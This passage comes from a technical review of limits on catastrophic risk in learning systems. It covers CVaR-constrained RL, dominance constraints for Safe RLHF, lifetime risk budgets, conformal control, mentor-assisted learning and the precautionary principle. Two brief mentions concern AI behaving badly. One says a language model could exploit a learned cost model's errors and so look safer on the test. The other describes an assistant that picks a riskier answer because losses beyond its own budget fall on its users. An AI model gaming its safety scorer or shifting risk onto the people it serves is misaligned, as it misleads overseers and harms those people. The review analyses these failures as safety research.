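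Hou and colleagues compared seven methods on five tasks, with five seeds each. On the navigation task Goal1, the sampled-CVaR method, which learns from the worst sampled runs, had a return of 17.1 and a cost per step of 0.05 in its worst test episode. PPO-Lagrangian, which constrains the mean, had a return of 18.8 and a worst cost of 2.0. On Button1, the returns were again similar, at 14.2 for sampled-CVaR and 14.8 for PPO-Lagrangian, while the worst costs were 0.28 and 1.35. But on Hopper, sampled-CVaR had a return of 607, against 3,498 for PPO-Lagrangian.

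These gains may come from stricter control of the mean. On Goal1 the sampled-CVaR method also had a far lower average cost, 0.02 against 1.46. On Button1 the method Hou and colleagues propose, which does not constrain CVaR, had a worst cost of 0.25 and a higher return. They did not retune the standard methods for their artificial cost, which combines a small penalty for large actions with a spike whenever the robot's observations as a whole become large. Each CVaR is the cost of the worst of 20 episodes. Still, 18 of the 175 final policies met the budget on average but exceeded it in their worst episode, which confirms that the gap between mean and tail is real.

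The proposed method adds a penalty where five separately trained cost critics disagree. In a controlled test, removing part of the training data increased disagreement about the situations removed, so disagreement can indicate that a situation is unfamiliar. But the same multiplier, λ, scales both this penalty and the mean cost. When the average cost is within budget and λ falls to zero, the penalty disappears too. In the running example, this would usually be the case until a catastrophe occurs.

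### Stochastic dominance for language models

In March 2026, Chittepu and colleagues replaced Safe RLHF's limit on the average cost score with their dominance constraint, which counts only improvements over a reference model:

weighted average over percentiles of max(reference cost − new cost, 0) ≥ κ.

The weights can be those of a spectral risk measure, such as CVaR.

During training, the method samples responses from the new model, scores them with a learned cost model and calculates the percentiles of those costs. Each response's reward is its helpfulness score minus a KL penalty, plus λ times a safety bonus. A response earns part of the bonus for every percentile whose cost it doesn't exceed, in proportion to how much lowering that percentile would help to meet the constraint. λ rises while the constraint is unmet. To get smooth gradients, the method treats the comparison of cost distributions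 as an *optimal transport* problem, which means finding the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement, and adds a term that spreads the matching over neighbouring costs.

This bonus is weak where the new model is worse than the reference, which is where a safety designer would want it to be strong. Lowering a cost percentile slightly there does nothing to meet the constraint. Smoothing reduces this problem, except for costs higher than any in the reference sample. A response with such a cost misses the bonus that safer responses earn, but it loses no more if its cost is a thousand times the reference's highest than if it is only slightly higher.

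Chittepu and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and trained it to follow instructions on the Alpaca dataset to produce the reference model. They then trained the reward and cost models on human comparisons from BeaverTails. They set κ to 10 and limited the average score in Safe RLHF to −10. Since the reference model's average was about 0, both methods had to improve on it by about ten points.

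On BeaverTails test prompts, the cost model rated 55% of the reference model's responses as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 97% for the version with CVaR weights, so most of the improvement came from having a safety constraint at all. Each of the seven dominance versions was also scored for risk using the weights it was trained with. Five had lower risk than Safe RLHF, though for the one with uniform weights the difference was smaller than the variation between seeds. The other two, one weighted towards VaR and one with linear weights, did no better than Safe RLHF.

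The researchers also tested the models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judge rated the version with exponential weights less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28% of comparisons and more harmful in 20%, with ties in the rest. For power weights the figures were 30% and 21%, and for uniform weights 38% and 40%. This is modest evidence that emphasising the tail helps on unfamiliar prompts. It comes from three seeds, one small model and pairwise comparisons that don't measure how harmful either response is.

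The method's main limitation is that every cost is a learned score. The same cost model provides the training signal and labels BeaverTails responses as safe or unsafe, so a language model that learns to exploit the cost model's errors would look safer on that test. As in Safe RLHF, the score is a weak measure of severity, so the responses in its tail may not be the most harmful. If the cost model scores a catastrophic response as harmless, that response counts among the safest, and no choice of weights can correct this.

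Emphasizing the tail can also magnify errors in the human feedback. Ni and Lai study an agent that maximizes the CVaR of its reward and learns from comparisons, some of which an adversary has reversed. An error concentrated in the worst fraction α of runs can count up to 1/α times as much as it would in the mean. Their bound on the agent's total shortfall has one part due to ordinary learning, which grows as 1/√α, and another due to the reversed comparisons, which grows as 1/α. Moving from the mean to the worst 1% therefore multiplies the first part by 10 and the second by 100.

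## Limiting the lifetime chance of irreversible harm

A limit on each run, or on an average over runs, suits harms that an operator can repair or pay for. Because even one irreversible harm can't be undone, the limit should instead apply to the chance that such a harm happens at least once over the system's lifetime.

### How small chances add up

If each run independently causes a catastrophe with probability p, the chance of at least one in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n:

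| Chance per run | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs | 1,000,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

The trusted operators in the running example cause a catastrophe once in a million runs, so 10,000 runs carry a risk of about 1%. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 built on their behaviour may cause a catastrophe once in 10,000 runs and still meet its guarantee, which applies to each run separately. At that rate, the risk over 10,000 runs is about 63%.

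These figures assume independent runs. Even if the runs aren't independent, the lifetime chance of catastrophe is at most n × p, where n is the number of runs and p is the chance of catastrophe on each run, but it can be much lower. For example, if a system has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a hidden flaw, and that flaw would cause a catastrophe on the first run, the lifetime chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000 however many runs follow. A designer who can't show that the risks overlap like this should plan for the upper bound. The number of runs includes those made by every copy of the system, so a thousand copies making ten runs each make 10,000 runs.

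### Lifetime budgets

A lifetime budget δ limits the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. If the designer knows that the system will run N times, each run can have an equal share, δ/N. With a budget of 1% and 10,000 runs, each run's share is a one-in-a-million chance.

If nobody knows how long the system will operate, the allowance can shrink over time. One schedule allows run t a risk of δ/(t(t + 1)). Since 1/(t(t + 1)) = 1/t − 1/(t + 1), neighbouring terms cancel in the sum, and the first n allowances add up to δ × n/(n + 1), which never reaches δ. For a budget of 1%:

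| Run | Allowed risk in that run | Total allowed so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 200 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1 in 11,000 | 0.91% |
| 100 | 1 in 1,010,000 | 0.99% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.9999% |

Half of the budget goes to the first run, where the system can seldom use that much. In the earlier example, the reckless policy earns 10 more per run than the cautious one but causes a catastrophe one time in 10,000. A budget of 1% would allow 100 reckless runs, but the schedule permits only about 19. The system can use the reckless policy in the first nine runs, which leaves most of their allowance unused, and then in a shrinking share of later runs that adds up to ten more.

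Keeping a running total of the risk wastes less of the permitted lifetime chance δ. Before each run, the designer calculates an upper bound on the run's chance of catastrophe, given everything that has happened so far, and adds it to the total. The designer stops before any run that would take the total above δ. This keeps the lifetime chance of catastrophe within δ even if the runs depend on one another.

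Both methods cap the benefit as well as the risk. A hundred reckless runs earn an extra 1,000 in total, so over a long life the average reward falls back toward that of the cautious policy. By contrast, the earlier limit of 2 on mean cost allows 2% of runs to be reckless indefinitely. Over a million runs, that would earn an extra 200,000, with an 86% chance of at least one catastrophe.

Cautious policies are seldom perfectly safe in practice. If the safest one available still causes a catastrophe once in a million runs, the account runs out after 10,000 runs, and the shrinking schedule stops the system after 99. The budget therefore limits how long the system may operate. Testing can't extend that limit much, because confirming a risk of one in 10 billion would take about 30 billion runs without a catastrophe. To continue indefinitely, the system needs either a barrier that makes the catastrophe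 impossible or a way to become safer as it learns.

### Waiting in order to learn

A risk-neutral agent can have reason to be cautious about irreversible choices. Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.9 and permanently loses 80 with probability 0.1. Its mean is 9 − 8 = 1, so an agent that compares only acting now with never acting will act. Now suppose the agent can first find out whether the action is safe, but the delay reduces the gain from 10 to 9. If the action proves dangerous, the agent doesn't take it and loses nothing. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so a risk-neutral agent that accounts for what it will learn waits.

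Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, argued that uncertainty about irreversible environmental damage justifies a more conservative approach. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral.

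The OECD defines *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the example, an agent that waits but learns nothing could still act later for a mean payoff of 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 80 = 0.1, so learning raises the value of waiting by 8.0, to 8.1. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole, which is 7.1 here because an agent without the information would act at once for a mean payoff of 1.

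The argument for waiting needs irreversibility, uncertainty and learning together. If the agent could undo the harm after losing only 8, acting at once would be worth 8.2 and waiting would be no better. The agent must also be able to learn without acting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would come with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. If an agent can learn what an action does only by taking it, waiting teaches it nothing. A trial at 1% of full scale might risk a loss of 0.8 instead of 80, unless the harm can spread from a small release.

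*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that even when all three conditions are met, it fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

Option value is also a reason to wait, not a limit on risk. Suppose the agent's test misses the danger one time in ten. Waiting is still worth 8.1 − 0.01 × 80 = 7.3, but the agent now causes the permanent loss with probability 1%, which would use up a whole lifetime risk budget in one decision. If waiting lost more than about 8.9 in value, the agent would not wait. Still, a designer whose agent rushes into irreversible actions should check whether it plans as if its beliefs will never change, because that fault has a different remedy from indifference to risk.

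### Guarantees that arrive too late

Many guarantees for systems that learn in use limit the average loss over a long period. Conformal decision theory provides an unusually general one. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, describe a controller with a single setting λ, where a higher λ means bolder decisions. After each decision, the controller observes a loss between 0 and 1 and applies the rule

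new λ = old λ + η × (ε − loss),

where ε is the target for the average loss and η is a step size.

Adding up these changes shows that the average loss over t decisions is exactly ε + (first λ − latest λ)/(ηt). It can stay well above ε only if λ keeps falling. The theory assumes that some setting λ_safe prevents this: if λ stays at or below it for K decisions, the average loss over those decisions is at most ε. This gives

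average loss ≤ ε + [(first λ − λ_safe)/η + K] / t,

and the last term fades as t grows. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

But like Overman and Bayati's adjustable impact penalty, the rule tightens only after a loss, and every clean run loosens it. With ε = 0.01, 10,000 clean runs raise λ by 100η. A catastrophe with the maximum loss of 1 then lowers it by only 0.99η, so it would take about 101 catastrophes in a row to return λ to its starting value. The guarantee would still hold, since 101 losses in 10,101 runs average 1%.

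A catastrophe that traps the system is worse still. If the system incurs a loss of 1 in every later run, no setting is safe and the theorem's assumption fails. If the catastrophe counts as a single loss, the theorem applies, but its bound allows that loss. Delayed feedback adds to the problem because the controller can't respond to an outcome until the agents learn it, which in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024) happens only some time after they decide.

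The method works better when small losses give warning of large ones. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a space full of recorded pedestrians. The loss depended on the robot's distance from the nearest person, so the robot could become more careful after coming close to someone, before it hit anyone. It avoided collisions when the step size was large enough, but collided when the step size was near zero. The target was an average distance of at least two metres, which by itself would allow an occasional collision.

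Another version sets λ in advance from n past decisions, using the boldest setting whose average loss on them is at most ε − (1 − ε)/n. The expected loss of the next decision is then at most ε, provided that decision resembles the past ones and bolder settings never reduce the loss. This limits risk beforehand, but only for one decision. A target of one in a million also requires about a million past decisions, because with fewer the permitted average loss is negative.

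### Asking a mentor

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let an agent that can't safely learn from its own catastrophes ask a mentor, such as a human supervisor, what to do. The payoff in each run is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that run, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T runs. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's product minus its own, and the goal is for regret to approach zero as T grows. The agent never sees the payoffs, because people can observe only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was.

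This goal is much stricter than making the average risk per run approach zero. If each of T runs has a risk of 1/√T, the average risk approaches zero as T increases. But at T = 10,000, the risk is 1% per run, and the chance of completing all the runs without irreversible harm is about 2 in 10^44.

The agent must be able to apply the mentor's answers in similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, meaning that if the agent copies what the mentor did in another situation, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between the two situations.

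Even so, their first theorem shows that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of runs, the worst-case regret goes to 1. In the worst case, then, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that an answer in one section gives no information about the others. With 10,000 sections, L = 1 and 100 questions, the agent has to guess in at least 99% of the sections. A wrong guess carries a risk of one in 40,000 on average. Over a million runs, about half the guesses are wrong, so the risks add up to about 12 and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million.

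The agent can do better if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and has a finite *VC dimension*. With two possible actions, this dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class can produce every combination of actions. The environment must also satisfy a density-ratio cap, which means that no set of situations can be more than a fixed number of times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. If an adversary picks the situations instead, the theorem requires the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter measure of simplicity.

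The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random times, and reduces the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the proposed action. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Both the regret and the share of runs with a question then go to zero. If n numbers describe a situation, the regret falls as T^(−1/(2n + 1)) and the share of questions as T^(−1/(4n + 2)), leaving out constants and logarithms:

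| Numbers describing a situation | Regret after a million runs | Share of runs with a question | Runs needed for a regret of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 10^6 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 37% | 10^14 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 10^42 |

The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but these rates are far too slow for a system that faces complicated situations.

In their 2025 sequel, Plaut and colleagues let the agent also pursue reward, in an environment with traps and no resets. Many earlier results compare the agent with a good policy only in the states that the agent itself reaches. An agent in a trap then counts as successful, because no policy could do better from there. Plaut and colleagues instead start the mentor and the agent in the same state and let them act separately. If the agent falls into a trap early with probability p, it loses about pT in reward on average over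 T steps, so its regret can grow more slowly than T only if p goes to zero as T grows.

If an algorithm's regret for avoiding catastrophe is at most R, measured as a sum instead of a product, then it provably loses at most (T + 1)R in reward. The same algorithm therefore solves both problems. Its regret in reward and its number of questions both grow as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)). For n = 10 numbers and T = 1,000,000 runs, that expression is still about half of T.

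### How good the mentor has to be

These guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the mentor causes a catastrophe in one run per million on average, an agent with no regret still has a 63% chance of causing at least one over a million runs. If the mentor is sure to cause one eventually, low regret over a long enough period does not limit the chance of catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell accept this limitation and want a mentor who is almost always safe over the whole period. They suggest that without one it may be better to avoid the application.

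The mentor must also follow a fixed policy and answer before the agent acts. A surgeon watching an AI system perform surgery might answer in time, but nobody could do so for a system that trades every millisecond. The sequel concedes that a mentor may not always be available and suggests that an agent might instead learn from bad but survivable experiences, as people do from food poisoning. The theory doesn't yet cover this.

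The assumption most likely to fail is that the agent can recognise unfamiliar situations. The algorithm needs exact distances between situations, and those distances must reflect differences in danger. In the sequel's example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumps above 3 mm, the agent has to treat the two as very different. Plaut and colleagues call reliable detection of unfamiliar inputs a major open problem. If a detector had a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing a fatal novelty on each run, the risk over 10,000 runs would be back to 63%.

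### The argument from ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that no risk of ruin is acceptable, because anyone who keeps taking even a small one will eventually be ruined with probability 1. They therefore want policymakers to treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable. They also argue that destruction that lasts forever does infinite harm, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit.

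"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" applies the principle only to irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system. The paper exempts small amounts of nuclear power because the damage would be local, but it includes genetically modified crops because they can spread and cross with wild plants.

The first argument works only if the risks add up without limit. A constant risk repeated forever does, but if the risk at step t is δ/(t(t + 1)), the total chance of ruin is at most δ, even over infinitely many steps. A one-time risk of one in 10,000 also stays at one in 10,000. Accumulation is a good reason to count future exposures, but it doesn't justify treating each exposure as certain ruin.

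The argument from infinite harm can't rank options if doing nothing also carries some risk of ruin, because every option then has an infinite expected cost. Taleb and colleagues reply in part that some risks are practically zero, since the earth has survived trillions of natural variations. That record is weaker evidence of safety in a world that people have already changed, where rejecting a new crop or medicine may also be dangerous.

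Most defenders of precaution therefore tolerate some catastrophic risk, but Orri Stefánsson shows in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018) that this is hard to do consistently. A planner who ignores negligible differences in risk could accept 10,000 changes in a row, each with a small benefit and an extra risk of one in a million, and end up with a 1% risk that would have been unacceptable in one step. A regulator who instead accepts any risk below a threshold could allow every chemical in a set when judging them one by one, but have to forbid the set as a whole, even if the chemicals don't interact. Avoiding this conflict requires evaluating all present and future policies together, which Stefánsson says is not feasible.

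Setting a lifetime budget means evaluating the risk from all of one system's runs together, which a developer who controls all the runs can do. Nobody does this for the combined risk from all developers' systems. If 100 independent systems each use up a lifetime budget of 1%, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 63%.

A *lexical* rule avoids thresholds of acceptable risk by minimising the probability of catastrophe first and using everything else only to break ties. It gives catastrophe priority without assigning it an infinite cost. But it requires giving up any benefit to reduce the risk by one in a trillion, and it still needs a definition of catastrophe. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, imagines a government deciding whether to impose a lockdown. Suppose that 1,000 extra patients in intensive care would count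 as a catastrophe, and the experts expect at most 999 without a lockdown. If one unreliable adviser predicts 1,000, no economic benefit can justify staying open. A vague threshold for catastrophe leads to circular choices or to situations where every option is forbidden. Stefánsson grants that this version of the problem may not arise for harms like extinction, which either happen or don't.

It also matters whose losses count as ruin. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that stop when their own budget reaches zero, while the people they work for bear the remaining losses. In one example, an assistant has a budget of 10 and one answer left to give. A moderate answer gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, for an average gain of 7. An extreme answer gains 10 with probability 0.95 and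 loses 100 otherwise, for an average gain of 4.5. Because the assistant can't lose more than 10, it calculates the average gain as 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the extreme one, so it gives the extreme answer. Representing a catastrophe only as the end of a run therefore has the same drawback as capping its cost, because the agent ignores any loss beyond that point.

### Time averages

The physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators question the use of expected values altogether. An expected value averages over many parallel copies of a situation, but a person lives through only one sequence of events. A process is *ergodic* if the average over parallel copies equals the average over time in a single long sequence. Repeatedly gambling one's whole wealth is not ergodic. Suppose each round multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Mean wealth grows by 5% per round, but a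 gambler who wins half the rounds loses about 5% per round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) is about 0.95. After 100 rounds, mean wealth is about 130 times the starting amount, while the gambler who wins half the rounds has about 0.5% of it left.

*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) discusses a gamble with the same two growth rates and notes that, in the long run, any individual's wealth declines with probability approaching one. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) presents the proposed replacement, which is to accept a gamble only if wealth would grow on average over time, and which requires no utility function.

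In *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023), the economist Alexis Akira Toda shows that in a standard investment problem, maximizing long-run growth gives the same answer as maximizing expected utility with a logarithmic utility function. Suppose a risky asset returns 5 percentage points more than a safe one on average, with a volatility of 20%. An investor who follows the growth rule puts 0.05/0.2² = 125% of their wealth into the risky asset, which requires borrowing. An investor who follows expected utility theory divides that share by their degree of risk aversion, so someone with a degree of 5 invests only 25%. The growth rule can therefore be much less cautious than ordinary risk aversion.

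Toda concedes that the special case won't trouble people who already reject expected utility. His main criticism is that the approach has produced few testable predictions. *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (2021) describes a case in which the theories do differ, because no utility function of wealth makes them agree when a payment's date is uncertain but its size is known. However, this difference concerns timing rather than ruin.

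The time average helps little with rare harms. If costs add up and the system keeps running, the average over one long sequence of runs equals the expected cost, which is 2 for both versions of the running example. If a catastrophe destroys everything, the growth rate is minus infinity at any positive probability of catastrophe, so the rule gives the same result for a risk of one in ten as for one in a trillion.

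Peters is right that an average over copies can hide what happens in nearly every individual sequence. A designer can fix this while still using expected values by scoring each possible lifetime of the system as 1 if it contains a catastrophe and 0 if it doesn't. The expected score is then the lifetime chance of catastrophe, which is what a lifetime budget limits.
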